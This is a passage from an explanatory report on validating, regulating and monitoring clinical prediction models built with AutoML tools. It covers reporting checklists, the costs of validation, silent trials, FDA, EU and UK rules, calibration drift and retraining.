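For item 21, a simple table of patients and events at each stage would have shown whether artificial patients had entered the gastric cancer team's test data. Item 22 is a problem for users of a cloud platform that doesn't let them export the model. For item 12c, an honest account would also include the runs the user abandoned.

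TRIPOD+AI covers only reporting, so a paper can satisfy every item and still describe a bad study. Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025) present *PROBAST+AI*, a tool for judging the study itself, as the successor to the PROBAST checklist. It has 16 questions about how a team developed the model and 18 about how it tested the model. Judging the two separately is useful for AutoML because a model from a careless search can still pass a sound external test, and a careful search doesn't make up for a bad test.

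Two questions from the original PROBAST would catch many AutoML errors: whether every predictor is available when staff would use the model, and whether the outcome definition leaves out the predictors. The model of diabetes remission after weight-loss surgery would fail both if a surgeon used it before operating. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, a review that applied PROBAST+AI, explains that the tool's checks on the analysis also cover sample size, missing data, leakage and overfitting.

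A reviewer can answer these questions only if the paper contains the information. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* used the older PROBAST partly because so many papers did not report their leakage safeguards, tuning, calibration and thresholds. A full assessment with the new version would mostly have measured poor reporting.

### What validation costs

Few published figures show how much work validation takes. The most useful come from *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022), which reports an audit of two models that predict death within about a year for patients at Stanford's hospital and clinics. The audit took 115 person-hours over eight to ten months.

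In the table, the patient numbers for the second, third and fourth tests assume a 5% event rate.

| Task | Patients | Sites | Skills | Time | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated build (SageMaker Canvas) | At least 250 | 1 | No coding | 2 minutes to 4 hours | Cloud fees |
| Nested cross-validation | The same ones | 1 | Some statistics, unless automated | About ten times the search | Computing only |
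| Test on later patients | 1,900 to 3,200 | 1 | Clinician, database staff, statistician | 11 to 18 months at 40 patients a week, plus follow-up | No published figure |
| Test at another hospital, from existing records | 1,900 to 3,200 | 1 more | The same, plus staff at the new site | No published figure | No published figure |
| Test in a subgroup of one in ten | 19,000 | Usually several | The same, plus good demographic data | No published figure | No published figure |
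| Stanford audit of two models | Small samples | 3 settings | Clinicians and data scientists | 115 person-hours over 8 to 10 months | Not reported |
| Test of Epic's second sepsis model | 227,091 visits | 4 health systems | Clinicians and informaticians | 2 to 17 months of data per site | Not reported |
| Dialysis-risk tool, from development to integration | Not reported | 1 | Not reported | Not reported | $220,000 |

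The 115 hours are probably a low estimate for a new model. Both models were already running in Stanford's record system, so nobody had to install an exported file. Lu and colleagues also accepted a wide interval for the O/E ratio, from 0.74 to 1.34. By the formula above, an interval that wide requires only about 175 patients in primary care, where they expected a fifth to be at high risk.

The researchers also saved time by asking doctors whether they would be surprised if the patient died within one or two years, rather than waiting to see who died. They counted "no" as the event, which makes the calibration hard to interpret. The observed-to-expected (O/E) ratios in the two hospital settings ranged from 1.5 to 3.0. This may mean that the models underestimated the risk of death, or that doctors answered "no" for many patients who would survive that period.

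Even this modest audit found that both models were less sensitive for Hispanic or Latino men whose race was recorded as "Other", which an overall score would have hidden. All ten clinicians who answered a survey afterwards said subgroup performance would affect their decision to use a model. The most common obstacles to routine audits were poor demographic data and lack of access to data, neither of which a better modelling tool would remove.

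### Which costs AutoML adds

Most of this work is necessary for any prediction model. A regression built by hand needs the same new patients, follow-up and subgroup checks. For both kinds of model, once the predictions and outcomes are in one table, a program can calculate every measure in this section within minutes, and AI agents can write much of the code. The Stanford audit would probably take fewer hours of work today, but it might still take nearly as many months to finish.

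AutoML does add some work. Someone has to correct the internal score for the bias from choosing the best-scoring model, document a search they didn't design, and keep the exported model running as the software packages it depends on change. The hospital that tests the model has to install it and check that its output is correct. A regression with eight variables fits in a spreadsheet and needs almost none of this work.

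Luo and colleagues hoped to make frequent rebuilding cheap, but it could cost far more because each training run produces a different model, and the old model's test results don't carry over. If a clinic sees 40 eligible patients a week and rebuilds its model every year, it will finish collecting 1,900 test patients for one version just as the next replaces it. If the old model still ranks patients by risk as well as before, but its predicted risks have become too high or too low, recalibrating it changes only two numbers and preserves most of the evidence about it.

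## Silent trials, approval and monitoring

A model that predicts well on another hospital's old records has still been tested only on data in which every laboratory result has arrived, the billing codes are final and no doctor has reacted to a prediction. A hospital can test the model on its own wards by first running it without showing clinicians its predictions, then letting a few clinicians use it, and finally comparing patients treated with and without it.

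### Running the model out of sight

In a silent trial, the hospital runs the finished model on live patient records and stores each prediction without showing it to the staff treating the patient. This is often the first time an exported AutoML pipeline runs on live data. A glucose column that was 5% empty in the research table may be 40% empty at admission, because the laboratory takes two hours to return a result. The pipeline will fill in the missing values and still produce a risk estimate. A silent trial also shows how many patients the model would flag on each shift.

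*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports on a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney had an obstruction. The model's AUROC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50, no better than chance, in a silent trial, where its predictions did not affect any child's care. The team traced the drop to changes in the children's ages, the side of the obstructed kidney and the image format. After corrections, the AUROC was 0.85 to 0.91 in two further silent datasets.

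A silent trial of a few weeks is enough to count alerts and find broken data feeds. Measuring calibration takes as long as any other test on new patients, which can be more than a year in a small clinic. The wait is useful because the silent trial may be the hospital's last chance to measure accuracy before the predictions affect care. Once staff see the predictions, they act on them, and the outcomes no longer show what would have happened without them.

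### First use by a few clinicians

DECIDE-AI (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) is a reporting guideline for the next stage, when a small group of clinicians uses the system on real patients. It has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. Researchers should report how they trained the users, how often users followed or overruled the system's advice, what errors and harms occurred, and whether anyone changed the software during the study.

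Some problems appear only at this stage, when clinicians see the model's output. A silent trial can be used to count a sepsis model's false alarms, but not to find out whether nurses start dismissing alerts in the second week or whether a doctor reads "35%" as a low risk. Studies at this stage are usually too small to show whether patients do better.

### Whether patients do better

Measuring how a model affects care requires a comparison, preferably a randomised one. Randomising individual patients is awkward, because a doctor who sees predictions for some patients may start treating the others differently. In a stepped-wedge trial, groups of clinicians or wards start using the model in random order until all of them have it. Researchers compare the groups already using the model with those still waiting, and allow for trends over time.

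*Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial with 78 cancer clinicians and 14,607 patients. A model used health records to predict death within six months. Clinicians received weekly emails listing high-risk patients and text reminders to talk with those patients about their wishes. Among high-risk patients, these conversations took place at 3.6% of visits before the intervention and 15.2% after it. A later analysis found that fewer of the patients who died had received cancer drugs near the end of life (7.5% with the intervention, 10.4% without it), but found no effect on hospice use or intensive care. The trial tested the model together with the emails and texts, so it can't show what the predictions would have achieved alone.

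An accurate alert can also do harm. In *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (2021), Wilson, Martin and colleagues randomised 6,030 patients at six American hospitals to an alert or usual care. The alert reported a kidney injury that had already happened, so prediction error could not affect the result. About 21% of each group got worse, needed dialysis or died. At the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% under usual care. Testing the alert's accuracy could not have revealed this difference. The researchers couldn't fully explain it, and it may be partly chance because it comes from only two hospitals.

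Few clinicians who build their own model will be able to run a trial of that size. But if a hospital already plans to introduce the model ward by ward, randomizing the order takes almost no extra work.

### American rules

American law treats software for diagnosis or treatment as a medical device unless it meets four conditions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's final guidance on them, and Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the version of 29 January. To stay outside device regulation, software must:

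- not analyse medical images or signals, such as an ECG trace;
- work from ordinary medical information, such as diagnoses and single test results;
- support a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement;
- let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Most models built from patient tables meet the first condition. The third condition used to be the obstacle, because in its 2022 guidance the FDA treated a risk score for a specific disease as a device function. The agency now says it doesn't intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A ten-year diabetes score looks very similar to one of the agency's examples, which predicts future cardiovascular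 events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test.

The same cardiovascular software would remain a regulated device if it predicted events in the next 24 hours. A sepsis alarm would also be regulated. The FDA reasons that a clinician facing an urgent decision has too little time to review the basis for the advice. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical. Wei and colleagues' septic shock alert, which would prompt antibiotics within an hour, surely supports a time-critical decision.

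AutoML users may not expect the second condition. The FDA expects well-understood and accepted sources to support the relevance of each input to patient care. An automated search through hundreds of columns may pick inputs with no accepted link to the disease, such as the corneal injury code in one of Ramadan and colleagues' models.

All four conditions concern what the software is for, not who built it. A separate federal regulation exempts licensed practitioners from registering devices they make solely for their own practice. A model running on every ward of a hospital fits that description less well, and the guidance isn't binding, so the hospital needs its own legal advice.

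### European rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation counts software intended for prediction or prognosis as a medical device. A company selling such software usually needs an assessment by an outside body. Article 5(5) spares hospitals most of this for devices that they make and use themselves, but they still have to meet the regulation's general safety and performance requirements. The hospital must also:

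- keep the device within the same legal entity and not produce it on an industrial scale;
- make and use it under an appropriate quality management system;
- justify in writing why no equivalent device on the market meets its patients' needs at an appropriate level of performance;
- document the design and performance, and publish a declaration identifying the device;
- review experience from clinical use and correct any problems.

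The condition about equivalent devices makes validation a legal matter. If a company sells an approved sepsis model, a hospital that prefers to use its own model needs evidence that the commercial one isn't good enough for its patients. The obvious evidence is a test of both models on the same local data. Because of the ban on transfers, a second hospital can't simply adopt the in-house model for patient care, even after a successful external test.

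In December 2025, the European Commission proposed removing both restrictions, according to Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*. The European Parliament's health committee has largely kept the Commission's proposal (RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*). Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that the full Parliament would vote in December. Parliament and the member states must then agree on a text. As of 5 December 2026, the existing conditions still apply.

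The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including risk management, data governance, logging, human oversight and accuracy. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them:

| System | Date when high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, which include emergency patient triage | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under other EU safety laws, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
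| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A medical device falls into the second row only if device law requires an outside assessment. A hospital using Article 5(5) doesn't need one, so these duties arguably don't apply to its model unless the model's use is listed in Annex III. This reading of the text is not settled. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026) adds that the Commission's device reform would make device law the main framework for medical AI, so the position could change again before 2028.

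The Act covers other systems in use before these dates only if their design later changes significantly. Retraining could therefore bring an old model under the Act, particularly if a new AutoML search replaces a regression with an ensemble.

### British rules

In Great Britain, the regulator (the MHRA) considers that a hospital hasn't put a device on the market if it makes the device and uses it only on its own patients within one legal entity, so the device regulations don't apply. Northern Ireland follows the EU rules. In England, the health service's clinical safety standards separately require organisations that make or deploy health software to keep a hazard log and a written safety case, and a trained clinician must approve both.

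The MHRA planned to adopt new rules in December 2026 for devices entering the market and bring them into force in June 2027, according to RAPS's *Euro Roundup*. A hospital starting a project now should check whether the final text changes the treatment of in-house software.

### Whether a SHAP plot satisfies any of this

A SHAP plot comes closest to satisfying the FDA's condition that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation. The agency describes software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram and fails this condition because clinicians can't tell which facts it took from the record or see the key variables behind each recommendation. They also don't have enough detail about the development and validation data to judge whether the results apply to their patients.

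A SHAP plot would help with the last of these, but it wouldn't describe the training patients or report a validation study. The FDA recommends giving clinicians both in plain language. A sepsis alarm would still fail with a SHAP plot because clinicians have too little time to review anything.

It might not even settle the question of key variables. The FDA wants information that the intended user can understand, and suggests that some developers may need usability testing to show this. Few of the people in Kaur and colleagues' survey understood the scores in a chart, despite their experience with machine learning. A clinician can check the sum in a points score or a short regression by hand, which seems a much safer way to meet the FDA's condition.

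Article 5(5) covers quality management, documentation and performance, so a SHAP plot would not meet any of its requirements. The AI Act requires that users of high-risk systems be able to interpret the output, and it mentions interpretation tools that human overseers should take into account. SHAP could help meet this requirement. Under the Act, overseers should also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion too much, and a plausible chart may make that bias worse.

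### What hospitals report doing

*Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. Of these, 65% used predictive models, and 79% of those hospitals had models from their record system's supplier. Among hospitals with models, 61% had tested accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had tested for bias.

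Hospitals that built their own models were more likely to report local tests, as were those with high operating margins and those belonging to larger health systems. This is encouraging for in-house models, but most hospitals building models in 2023 probably had a data team to test them, so the finding is weak evidence about clinicians working alone with no-code tools.

A later brief from the US health department, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025), gives higher figures for 2024. About four in five hospitals with predictive models reported evaluating them for accuracy, three-quarters for bias, and four in five reported some checking after launch. Practice may have improved, but part of the rise could come from differences in how the two analyses counted hospitals that had tested only some of their models.

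Both sets of figures are self-reported, and neither shows how good the tests were. A hospital that compared predictions with outcomes in 100 patients could truthfully say it had tested its model.

### Drift

Drift occurs when a hospital changes but the model it uses stays the same. The patients may change, for example when a nearby maternity unit closes. Treatment may improve, so that the same measurements carry a lower risk. Or the data may change, for example when a laboratory starts reporting creatinine in different units.

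Davis, Lasko and colleagues built models from one year of admissions to American veterans' hospitals and followed their performance for the next nine years (*Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, 2017). Discrimination remained stable, but all the models increasingly overestimated risk. Random forests and neural networks stayed calibrated over a wider range of risks than the regressions did, which is an advantage of the algorithms that AutoML tends to choose.

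A successful model can also look as though it has drifted. Suppose it flags 100 patients with an average predicted risk of 40%, and treatment then prevents half of the 40 expected events. Only 20 occur, so the model appears to overestimate risk twofold. If the hospital retrains on these records, the new model will predict a 20% risk for such patients. If the treatment threshold is 30%, staff will stop treating them and the events will return. The hospital must record who saw each prediction and what they did about it to interpret such figures.

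### What to monitor, and how often

The observed-to-expected ratio is the obvious measure to track, but it is slow to detect miscalibration when there are few events. The table shows how far the ratio could differ from 1 by chance if a perfectly calibrated model were used in a clinic with 40 eligible patients a week and a 5% event rate.

| Period | Patients | Expected events | Range of the ratio by chance |
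|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 160 | 8 | 0.51 to 1.96 |
| 13 weeks | 520 | 26 | 0.69 to 1.45 |
| 52 weeks | 2,080 | 104 | 0.83 to 1.21 |

A monthly chart would mostly show noise, and a clinic that recalibrated after every bad month would probably make the model worse. Even after a year, an error of 15% could go unnoticed. Predictions about events ten years away can't be checked this way soon enough to be useful.

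A database analyst can check the inputs much sooner, without waiting for outcomes. Each week, the analyst can count the predictions and the missing values in each column, calculate the share of patients flagged, and compare column averages with those in the training data. The change of creatinine units would show up within days. These checks don't need a statistician, and a platform could run them automatically. They can't detect a change in the relationship between the measurements and the outcome, so the slower comparison of predictions with outcomes is still necessary.

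### A retrained model is a new model

A hospital that finds drift can easily upload newer data to the platform and run the search again, but this produces a new, untested model. Smaller changes preserve more of the existing validation evidence.

| Change | What carries over | What needs testing again |
|---|---|---|
| Raise or lower all the risks by a constant on the log-odds scale | The ranking of patients | Calibration in later patients, and the number flagged |
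| Recalibrate with a new intercept and slope | The ranking, if the slope is positive | The same, especially among high-risk patients |
| Refit the same algorithm with the same variables | Definitions and timing of the variables | Discrimination, calibration, net benefit and subgroups |
| Run a new automated search | The outcome definition, if nobody changed it | All of the above, plus leakage, the live data feed and the instructions for staff |

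The smallest change that fixes the problem is usually best. If the ranking has also worsened, the hospital needs a new or refitted model.

A better AUROC isn't enough reason to switch models. Two models with similar scores can give the same patient very different risks, so the hospital should run both on the same recent patients and count how many are above the treatment threshold under one model but below it under the other. A clinician can then read some of those patients' records. The new model can also run silently beside the old one at little extra cost, because the data feed already exists. This comparison is imperfect, since staff are still acting on the old model's predictions and may prevent some of the events both models are meant to predict.

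The FDA already accepts "predetermined change control plans", in which a manufacturer sets out planned changes and the tests they must pass. The Commission's reform would introduce similar plans in the EU, and Solicitors Journal suggests that adaptive AI is one reason. These plans are for manufacturers seeking approval, but an in-house team could also benefit from writing down, before launch, what would trigger an update, which patients it would be tested on and what result would stop it.

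### Hospitals without a statistician

A clinician and a database analyst can handle the weekly input checks. They can also calculate the observed-to-expected ratio if a statistician has written the script and set the limits for action. That might take a few days of outside help at the start, perhaps from a university or a larger hospital in the same network. Recalibration could work the same way, with the statistician reviewing the result before it goes live.

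Each new search can produce new problems, so somebody who didn't build the model should check the timing of its variables, the test data and the results in subgroups. A current AI agent can write the code and do the calculations, probably well. But a second run by the same agent isn't an independent check, since it may repeat the first run's mistakes, as the agent at Moorfields often did. Someone at the hospital also needs the authority to switch the model off.

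If no one is available for this work, the hospital would do better to use an established score that outside researchers maintain, such as QDiabetes. It would still have to check the score on its own patients, but not rebuild it.
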